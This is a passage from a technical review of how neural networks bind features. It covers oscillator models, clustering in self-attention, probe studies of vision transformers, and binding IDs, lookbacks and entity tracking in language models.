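$$-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{i,j} g_i\,g_j\,\langle\boldsymbol{\mu}_i, \boldsymbol{\mu}_j\rangle$$

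to the energy, where *g* is a unit's output. Aligning the oscillators of two active units therefore lowers the energy. The theory also shows how the same ordinary units could perform two different computations, with the oscillators determining which set of connections is in effect.

To test the coupling, they trained a Hopfield network to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 97.2% accuracy. They then froze its weights, swapped the labels for 0 and 1, and trained only the oscillators and the coupling strength. Accuracy on the new labels rose from 76.3% to 97%. In a harder version, a second digit shown to the oscillators determined whether the labels should be swapped, and accuracy rose from 86.8% to at most 93.6%.

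The oscillators can thus change how a fixed network responds, even to another input. But their effect on the weights resembles LoRA, a common way to adapt language models by adding a simple correction to their weights. The main experiments compare the adapted network with the unadapted one, but not with a network given an ordinary correction of similar size. They therefore show that oscillators can supply a correction, but don't test whether oscillation makes it better than an ordinary one.

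### Clustering in ordinary self-attention

Self-attention can cluster tokens without added oscillators. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved that when a transformer's weights are the same in every layer, the vectors representing the tokens tend to gather into clusters as the number of layers grows. They also proved that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form.

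Later work often uses a simpler model in which each token is a vector **x** of length 1 and the layers act like moments in time:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}_i}{dt} = \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\langle\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_k\rangle}}$$

The projection is the same as AKOrN's. The attention weights *a* favour tokens that point in similar directions, and β determines how strongly. When β is 0, all *n* tokens have equal weight. In two dimensions, each vector is then just an angle, and the equation becomes

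$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

This is the Kuramoto model without natural frequencies. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) describes Kuramoto synchronisation as the simplest member of a broader family of attention models. Real transformers use many more than two dimensions, but *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) gives a clustering result that holds in three or more dimensions for any β ≥ 0.

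A larger β allows several clusters to coexist for a while. When β is 1, a token 30° away gets about four times as much weight as one 120° away. When β is 5, it gets more than 900 times as much, so distant clusters hardly affect each other. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how these clusters can persist through many layers before merging, so the tokens in a transformer with a limited number of layers may never all coincide.

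The choice of attention rule changes the groups that form. Linear attention uses the dot product itself as the weight, without a softmax. In two dimensions this multiplies the sine in the Kuramoto equation by a cosine, which gives

$$\cos(\theta_j - \theta_i)\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Tokens less than 90° apart now attract each other, while those further apart move towards opposite directions. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) uses this connection to analyse linear attention in two dimensions.

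These results weaken the argument that a network needs oscillators to form groups. They also make repeated self-attention an especially important control for AKOrN, because self-attention already lets tokens align with one another.

But the mathematics does not show that trained transformers group features by object. The models leave out much of a real transformer, including the layers that process each token separately and the changes in weights from one layer to the next. In the simplest version, tokens move towards those they already resemble, so two red patches from different objects could end up together while a red and a blue patch of the same object stay apart. Learned weights could make tokens from the same object attract each other despite such differences, but the clustering theorems do not show that training produces those weights.

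## How image models record which features belong together

The clustering theorems leave open whether trained networks group features by object, but researchers can test this directly. Most current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of small square patches and represent each patch by a token. Self-attention updates these tokens from layer to layer. Many models also have a summary token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. These models have no oscillators or phases, so any record of which features belong together must take another form.

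### Measuring binding in bits

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each scene with two lists. The feature code *F* has an entry for every feature, which is 1 if the feature appears anywhere in the scene and 0 if it does not. The object code *O* does the same for every possible object, meaning every combination of features.

They measure uncertainty as entropy, *H*. When *n* possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two gives 1 bit. If *Z* is a model's representation of the scene, its binding information is

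$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once *Z* is known.

Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. All four features are present in both cases, so *F* is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the possible objects are red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, *O* is (1, 0, 0, 1) in the first case and (0, 1, 1, 0) in the second. Knowing every feature therefore leaves one bit of uncertainty about how they are paired. A representation provides all of that bit if it settles the pairing and none of it if it contains only the features. If it always makes one of the two arrangements 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it provides 0.53 bits. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues propose similar pairs of test images, which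 share all their features but combine them differently.

When the features also vary from scene to scene, a model gets credit for knowing them. Suppose each scene has two objects that differ in colour and shape, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. There are 28 × 28 = 784 possible sets of features, or 9.6 bits, and the pairing adds 1 bit. A plain list of features would then score 9.6 out of 10.6 bits, or 91%, without any information about the pairing. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate the part beyond features:

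$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction is valid because the objects in a scene determine its features. For the plain list, it gives 9.6 − 9.6 = 0.

### Summary tokens and patch tokens

Huang and colleagues estimated these quantities with probes, small networks trained to predict a property from another model's activations without changing that model. A probe's prediction error, measured in bits, cannot on average fall below the true uncertainty that remains about the property once the activations are known. A poor probe therefore makes *I*(*O*;*Z*) look smaller than it is.

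They tested DINOv2-Large, a successor to DINO, on images made from eight colours and eight shapes. Each image used six of the colours and six of the shapes, and showed 18 of the 36 possible combinations without overlap. The test images had an entropy of 39.9 bits, equivalent to about a trillion equally likely scenes. The features accounted for 7 bits, and the way they were combined accounted for the other 32.9.

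| Probe | Tokens it reads | Binding information | Part beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Quadratic | Summary | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Deep network | Summary | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Attention, then quadratic | All patches | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The best probe recovered less than half of the binding information from the summary token. It was still about 90% accurate at detecting whether a particular object was present, compared with 72% for always answering no. But there are 64 possible objects, and the remaining uncertainty about each one adds up to 20.6 bits.

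The patch tokens hold nearly all of this information. For each possible object, the probe learned how to weight the patches, then used the weighted average of their tokens to predict whether the object was present. When it was, the probe nearly always gave the most weight to a patch on that object. Location probably explains much of this result, because objects that don't overlap occupy different patches.

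*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast in SigLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. The probes had to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which left the count of each colour and shape unchanged, and counted a success only if the probe was right both before and after the swap. Chance was 2.8%. Probes that read the summary token or the plain average of all patches scored 3.2% and 3.5%, while one that learned which patches to weight more heavily scored 93.5%.

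All of these probes were almost perfect when the target appeared alone, so the other objects caused the failure. The plain average covers all 729 patches of the image, so if a swap changes only the target's four patches, the average moves by just 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the average change in those four. Changes elsewhere in the scene easily hide such a small shift. A probe's failure on a summary may therefore be weak evidence about what the rest of the model represents.

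Probes find less binding information when images are harder. Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average patch token and tested the combination on images of rendered solids. The score for information beyond the features themselves rose from 45% to 59% as they raised the camera so that the solids hid less of one another. For photographs, the three models they tested scored between 40% and 47%, but these figures are less certain because the researchers had to assume how often different combinations of features occur.

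### Why the probe has to multiply

A linear probe, which adds up a model's activations with fixed weights, found almost none of the information beyond features in the summary token. The figure of 0.8% understates how well it did, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information found by a quadratic probe from the linear probe's total of 5.7 bits. A linear probe finds only 2.6 bits of feature information, and subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%. The quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together, still found four times as much information beyond features.

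A small example explains the need for multiplication. Suppose a model stores one number for red and one for square. Each is +1 if the feature belongs to the first object and −1 if it belongs to the second:

| Red | Square | Same object? | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | *a* + *b* | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −*a* − *b* | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | No | *a* − *b* | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | No | −*a* + *b* | −1 |

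The two sums for "yes" average to zero for any weights *a* and *b*, and so do the two for "no", so no cutoff can put both "yes" cases above both "no" cases. The product does separate them. Phase works the same way, since only the difference between two phases indicates grouping.

Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe that resembles this example. It extracts a vector for each colour and each shape from the summary token, then uses the dot product of the vectors for red and square to predict whether there is a red square. It had a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probe but recovered only 2.4 bits less information. Much of the binding information in the summary token therefore fits a scheme in which features of the same object have matching vectors.

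Vectors of this kind can also represent a feature that belongs to more than one object, which a single phase cannot. For example, if square has the vector (1, 0), triangle has (0, 1) and red has their sum, (1, 1), then red has a dot product of 1 with each shape, while the two shapes have a dot product of 0 with each other. The red square and the red triangle therefore stay separate. The experiment does not establish that DINOv2 uses sums like this, but each colour in the images belonged to three objects on average, so a code that put each colour in only one group would not have worked.

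### Which patches belong to one object

A simpler question is whether a model represents two patches as parts of the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to answer this from pairs of patch tokens in photographs. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with text, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. All three models are vision transformers, so architecture alone does not explain the differences.

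Quadratic probes again did better than linear ones. They also did better than a probe that assigned each patch to a class, such as car, and then compared the classes. In a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the model's middle layers distinguished the individual cars. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

The accuracy arises partly because patches from the same object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how often a probe recognised two patches of the same object. Accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6% for those covering at least 64. Distance was the main cause, since the decline was about the same for small and large objects when the patches compared were equally far apart.

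Singal's probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Part of what looks like a tag for an individual object is therefore information about its class. A tag for binding also has to separate objects of the same class, such as two dogs.

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared such groupings with human judgements. They showed 72 people photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. People were right 90% of the time. A small network given the two corresponding patch tokens from DINOv3, the next model in the series, was right 91.9% of the time.

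The researchers also trained the small network to predict how long people took to answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.35, which is close to the limit, because the average times from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.42. People took longer when two dots on the same object were farther apart, and the predictions reproduced this. DINOv3's tokens contain information about which pairs people find difficult, but the model does not copy the gradual spread of activity that Roelfsema proposes, because it goes through the same number of layers however far apart the dots are.

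Among nine models, those whose patches within an object were most similar to each other also predicted human reaction times best. Adeli and colleagues then trained weaker models to copy the pattern of similarities between DINOv3's patches. This raised the weaker models' accuracy on the dot task by roughly 8 to 18 points and improved their predictions of reaction times. Training two of these models to copy DINOv3's summary token instead did not improve their predictions.

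In this study, MAE scored 80.7% on the dot task, ahead of transformers trained on labelled images, which scored 71% to 72%. In Li and colleagues' earlier study, MAE scored well below such a transformer. The models' ranking therefore depends on the probe and the test as well as on what the models represent.

Like the object masks from oscillator networks, these results concern which regions belong together, not which colour goes with which shape.

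### Present in the model, or used by it

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it, because the researchers train the probe separately and the model may have no equivalent of the probe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that the model uses information about which patches belong to the same object. In the middle layers, patches paid slightly more attention to patches that the probe assigned to the same object, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20, which account for at most 4% of the variation. They also shuffled the part of the tokens that their probe relied on and retrained the layers that divide the image into objects. The overlap between predicted and true objects fell from 35% to 28%. This suggests that the information matters for the task, but shuffling could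 also have damaged other information in the same part of the tokens, and they do not claim to have established a causal link.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, provide much stronger evidence of use. They studied Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. When the model describes an object, some of its attention heads (the parallel parts of a self-attention layer) first determine the object's position. Heads in later layers then use that position as a tag to fetch the colour and shape from the corresponding patches.

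To test this, the researchers showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one. They averaged the difference between the key vectors at two positions over many images, so that it would reflect position rather than any particular colour. They used this average to swap the position tags of two objects inside the model, which then reported the other object's colour. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in the layers that contain the fetching heads, and far less effective in earlier layers. This test showed that changing the tag changes the model's answer as predicted, which a probe cannot show.

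### Binding failures in vision-language models

A model with such a mechanism can still make mistakes. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks that psychologists use to study attention. The models had no trouble finding a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. But when they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially with more.

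The number of objects alone cannot explain this, since the number made no difference when the target had a colour of its own. The models also made more mistakes when describing scenes whose objects shared more features. For instance, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may wrongly report a yellow X, an error that resembles people's illusory conjunctions.

Separating the objects helped in a task where the models had to report the features of several pairs of shapes. GPT-4v got everything right 85% of the time when all the pairs were in one image and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. Campbell and colleagues also conclude from the errors that the models must represent colours and shapes with shared features, because a model with a conjunction unit for every combination would not confuse combinations. The errors do suggest this, though conjunction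 units could also cause mistakes if they responded to similar combinations.

These were leading models in 2024, and their scores do not describe today's models. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. The model correctly judged whether an object was present 82% to 87% of the time, but scored close to chance on some tests that depend on how features and objects go together.

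### Pointing at one object at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined how these errors arise and how training can remove them. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, it attended more to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to objects that shared neither. The researchers then trained one version to answer directly and another to point to each object first, by writing its coordinates followed by its shape and colour.

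Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on new combinations of colour and shape, with up to 50 copies of the target. More copies should make the task easier, but only the version that pointed still did well. The other had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only for images like those in its training set.

The counting results show an even larger gap between the two versions but are harder to interpret. After training on images with up to ten objects, the direct version scored 0% on images with more than ten, while the pointing version still did well. The direct version had never had to give an answer above ten in training, so it might have failed even if it had bound every feature correctly. The pointing version could work out the total from its own list. Neither version was especially good at counting objects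 in photographs, although pointing again helped with larger numbers.

Pointing also makes the model write more before it answers, which gives it more computation. To check whether the extra computation alone was enough to explain the benefit, the researchers trained one version that wrote dots in place of the coordinates and another that described each object before giving its coordinates. Both did worse than the version that gave the coordinates first. The order matters because a model that has just written a location can use it to select the features it describes next.

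The researchers also examined Molmo, a model whose developers had already trained it to point. Its attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates it wrote. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model tended to write the later object's coordinates, then continued from there, skipping the objects in between. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking a few of the heads responsible for this search greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking random heads had little effect. Qwen2.5-VL therefore relies on this search to produce its answers.

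This resembles the way people group one curve at a time, since dealing with objects in turn keeps their features from mixing. But people's attention seems to spread gradually through an object, whereas the model's attention jumps to a location and the model then describes what is there. Binding by rate enhancement also leaves unexplained how features stay grouped in memory after attention moves on. The model has this kind of memory because each description stays in its text.

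Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model separately for each task, on examples that included the correct coordinates. Such examples are easy to make for generated images of coloured shapes but impractical for the full range of questions people ask about images. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results and doesn't need worked examples, might teach it to attend to objects in turn across a wider range of tasks.

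## How language models record which attribute belongs to which entity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. "Alice is tall and Bob is calm" poses the same binding problem as a red square beside a blue circle, because the model must track which attribute belongs to which entity. Language models rely heavily on the order of the tokens to do this.

### What one token position can hold

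The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token's position, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads compare a query from one position with keys from others, and copy information mainly from the positions where the dot product of query and key is large. Heads in these models can't attend to later positions, so a word's vector can contain information about earlier words but not later ones.

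Language models bind attributes to entities partly by position. In "the red square and the blue circle", an attention head can copy red to the position of "square" and blue to the position of "circle". Each position then holds the features of one object, much as an image patch does.

Binding gets harder when one position has to refer to several entities. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as patient or brave. Probes applied at the full stops in a description could read that character's trait almost perfectly, and often the previous character's trait too. The directions for "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, so one position can hold two characters' traits without mixing them up.

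The model made only limited use of what it stored about the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by patching, or replacing some of the model's activations with those from another prompt. Patching the stored information changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?", but had virtually no effect on answers about whether anyone was tall or which character was tall. For those questions, the model relied on the tokens of the character's own description.

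Another test used sentences in which two people share one object: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above the chance level of 50%, and several much larger open models often failed. Even a score of 75% would not show success, since a model could reach it by storing one link on each object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each link had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own link.

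Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025, handled the original sentences most reliably. They might use a separate vector for each combination of person and verb, like a conjunction unit, keep the two links in separate directions, or spread them over neighbouring tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey tested only the models' answers, so they could not tell which of these methods the models used.

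### Binding IDs

A name and its attribute often stand at different positions, so the model needs a way to link them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They then asked which city one of the two people lives in. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, marked each pair with a binding ID, a label that it added to both the name and the country:

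$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here *f* is the vector for the name *e* or the country *a*, and *b* is the vector for pair number *k*. Strictly, an ID consists of two vectors, one for names and one for attributes, which the model matches to each other. Neither vector depends on which name or country it marks.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts, which cancelled out the names and countries and left only the difference between the first and second IDs. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand swaps their IDs. If the theory is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often its answers still agreed with the text.

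| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of IDs restored the original answers because each name matched its own country again. In another test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position signals that attention uses for the two names, or for the two countries. The answers hardly changed, so the model was matching IDs rather than picking the nearest country.

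The IDs also worked across tasks. With three people, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with IDs measured on the same task and 87% with IDs from texts that listed all the names before any of the countries. Accuracy was only 47% with IDs from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

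### Vector tags and phase tags

A binding ID plays the same role as phase in binding by synchrony. Both are temporary labels that don't describe the object, and they matter only for whether they match other labels. Both also fail when labels are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly the same ID, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%. Similarly, a neuron would have difficulty separating two groups that fire a millisecond apart.

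In binding by synchrony, each group of features has its own phase in a cycle, so the groups must be active at different times, and each extra group needs its own share of the cycle. A binding ID is instead a direction in the model's activation space, so all the IDs in a text are available at once, and attention can pick out the right one in a single step. For example, if the question about Bob produces the query (0, 5), and the keys for France and Thailand are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 0 and 5, and a softmax gives Thailand more than 99% of the attention. If the two keys are swapped, France gets that share instead.

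Phase-based networks that use vectors, such as Rotating Features, are more like binding IDs than like neurons that fire at different times, because both the networks and binding IDs use directions as tags.

A token could also carry the sum of two IDs, like a colour shared by two shapes in an image model. If "food" carried both Alice's and Bob's IDs, it would match both names but still not show who cooked and who ate. That would require an ID that varies with the verb, or something like the separate role units that earlier models synchronised with names. Bogdan and Lindsey report that the ID on "food" differs somewhat between "Alice prepares food" and "Alice consumes food".

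A model with room for many directions may not be able to use them. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read several pairs of entities and obligations, then some interfering text, and had to recall one of the pairs. Models in the Pythia family could handle only three to six pairs at once, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, reached the highest capacity that the test could measure. The similarity between Pythia's limit and the number of groups that might fit into a gamma cycle looks like a coincidence, because nothing in a transformer corresponds to the length of the cycle, and the difference between the two families seems to come from how their developers trained them.

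### Looking back for the answer

A label is useful only if the model can retrieve it at a later position. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this step in Llama-3-70B. They gave the model stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

This mechanism is called a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label, the address, with information it may need later, the payload. It moves another copy, the pointer, to the position where it needs the answer. The model forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address. Because the query matches the key, attention copies the payload to that position.

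The labels here record order, such as "first person" or "second drink". Answering takes two lookbacks. One uses the labels of the person and the container to find the drink's label, such as "second drink". The other uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

One experiment separates finding an entity's label from retrieving the word it refers to. In one story the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In another story the correct answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final position from the tea story into the coffee story. If the vector contained the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up that label in the coffee story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model answered "beer" when they copied the vector from layers 34 to 52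 and "tea" when they copied it from layers after 56, so it retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

When a story stated that one person could see what the other did, a further lookback let the model use the observed person's actions to work out what the observer believed. Because the stories had only two people, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback fetched. Each experiment also used only 80 stories, and the model had answered all of them correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its mistakes.

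### Three routes to an answer

When a story has two people, "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order was often not enough. They identified three ways in which models retrieve an answer.

Their experiments used pairs of texts like these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
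- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers ran the model on the question about Ann, took the vector at the final position just before the model retrieved its answer, and patched it into the run on the question about Tim. Each route would lead to a different answer after this patch.

| Route | What the patched vector points to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
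| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | – | Tea |

In the lexical route, the position of "ale" can store the name Ann for a later question to match. This route fails on a question such as "Who loves tea?" because the model reads "Tim" before "tea", and attention cannot carry "tea" back to Tim's position. The reflexive route can answer such a question because the position of "tea" stores a pointer to Tim. The word "tea" in the question retrieves the pointer, and the final position uses it to fetch the name.

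The model could also have answered "pie" because the patched vector already contained the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" with "cod", which did not appear in the other text. The model did not answer "cod", and this is what one would expect if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they instead patched the next layer, after the model had retrieved the word, the model answered "cod".

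In Gemma-2-2B, the positional route dominated for the first and last of 20 groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the one the positional route pointed to, which suggests that the model records only roughly which group is, say, the ninth. The lexical and reflexive routes were more precise. The model used mainly the reflexive route when the answer was the first item in its group, mainly the lexical route when it was the last, and both when it was in between. The positional route worked better in the middle of shorter lists, which may help explain why earlier studies with two or three entities emphasised order.

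The researchers combined the three routes in a formula for the score of group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional route adds a bell curve centred on the group *i*_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. The lexical and reflexive routes each add a single spike, at *i*_L and *i*_R. The weights *w* set how much each route counts. The researchers fitted the weights and σ to the results of their patching experiments.

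The predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for combinations of positions left out of the fitting. A version with only a sharp positional route scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because it often gave a high probability to the wrong group. As the earlier results suggested, removing the lexical route cut the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer was the last item in its group, and removing the reflexive route cut it from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer was the first.

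These scores come from an artificial conflict, in which the patched vector points to three different groups. In ordinary text the routes point to the same group, so the model can get the answer right even if one is weak. But when the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical route weakened and the positional one became more blurred, which may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long document. The overall pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers tested only two of them on all ten kinds of text.

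The lexical route hardly needs an arbitrary tag, because the name serves as one. This avoids running out of distinguishable labels. But two people called Ann would share a tag, and the model would need their order or some other detail to tell them apart.

### When the facts change

Suppose box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and someone then swaps the contents of R and S. By the time the model processes the sentence about the swap, it has already computed the vectors for "rabbit" and "sock", and later text cannot change them. It could write a complete new record of the boxes at a later position, or keep the old record and compute the effect of the swap when it is asked about a box.

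Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence for the latter in two Gemma and two Llama models. Patching the end of the sentence about the swap mainly affected the answer for the box in question. Patching the position just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. To answer what is in R, the model seems to redirect the pointer from R's original ID to S's, then retrieve "sock" from where the text first mentioned it.

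A small circuit of attention heads accounts for most of a model's ability to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Oh and Demberg kept 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. In the other three models, between 4% and 11% of the heads recovered most or all of the accuracy.

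They then shifted the binding ID in the query, in the keys of the boxes and objects, or in both. If the heads work by matching the ID in the query to the ID in the keys, changing only one should redirect attention to another pair, and changing both should leave attention on the original pair. The table shows how often the pair that received the most attention changed as intended.

| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
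|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

The results for Gemma-2-9B matched the prediction. In the Llama models, shifting the query did almost nothing, and shifting both the query and the keys had much the same effect as shifting the keys alone. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models match queries with keys, while Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. The evidence for a difference between the families is thin, because the larger Gemma model showed only small effects. Attention in Llama also depends on the dot product of a query and a key, so its queries must contain something that selects the right pair. The method would miss an ID that isn't stored as a fixed direction in the average query.

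Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found that models do not keep a running record of the boxes. Just before CodeLlama-13B answered a question about one box, probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. Probes for which box held each mentioned object stayed below 30%. The model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies a box.

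This works for adding objects but causes trouble when the text removes one. The model marks the removed object with a tag that makes it less likely to name that object, but the tag that affects its answer does not specify the box. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of mistake from this and then tested for them:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
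|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It helped less with the peach, where the model also has to put two events in the right order. These failures are binding errors because the model represents the removal and what was removed, but doesn't link the removal to the right box.

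### What makes the mechanisms emerge in training

Language models develop binding IDs during training, without anyone designing them in. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see when symbolic mechanisms appear. They call a mechanism symbolic if it represents a role, such as "first item" or "second pair", independently of what fills it.

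In the main task, a network was given an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and had to complete a new example with the same pattern. The researchers then replaced the network's average activity for one rule with that for the other and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network gave the answer that the other rule required. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses it.

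More varied training data raised the flip rate. The rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. The most informative experiment restricted some tokens to one role during training, so that the network could learn each token's usual role instead of the rule. As the share of restricted tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly 0%, even though the networks still did almost perfectly on data like their training data. A network trained on a small vocabulary with fully restricted tokens failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

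Networks can therefore perform well before they develop the mechanism, or without developing it. With small vocabularies, networks first solved the task non-symbolically, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

Li and Webb also trained networks to bind attributes to entities, with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the binding IDs produced the other person's attribute every time after varied training, but only 44% of the time when every token had a fixed role as an entity or an attribute. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the rate was 23%. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, so a binding ID can develop without oscillators or attention.

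Every input in that experiment had the same five places, so "first pair" and "second pair" always referred to the same parts of the input. A network without attention might find it much harder to assign IDs in free text, where a name can appear anywhere. The networks were also small, and Li and Webb leave open how these mechanisms develop in large models trained on mixed data.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) gives further evidence that training data affects how a model binds. Models trained only on text relied on the positional route when answering questions about up to eight objects. Models that also trained on images switched to matching content, even when the questions were in text.

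### Characters in a text and the model itself

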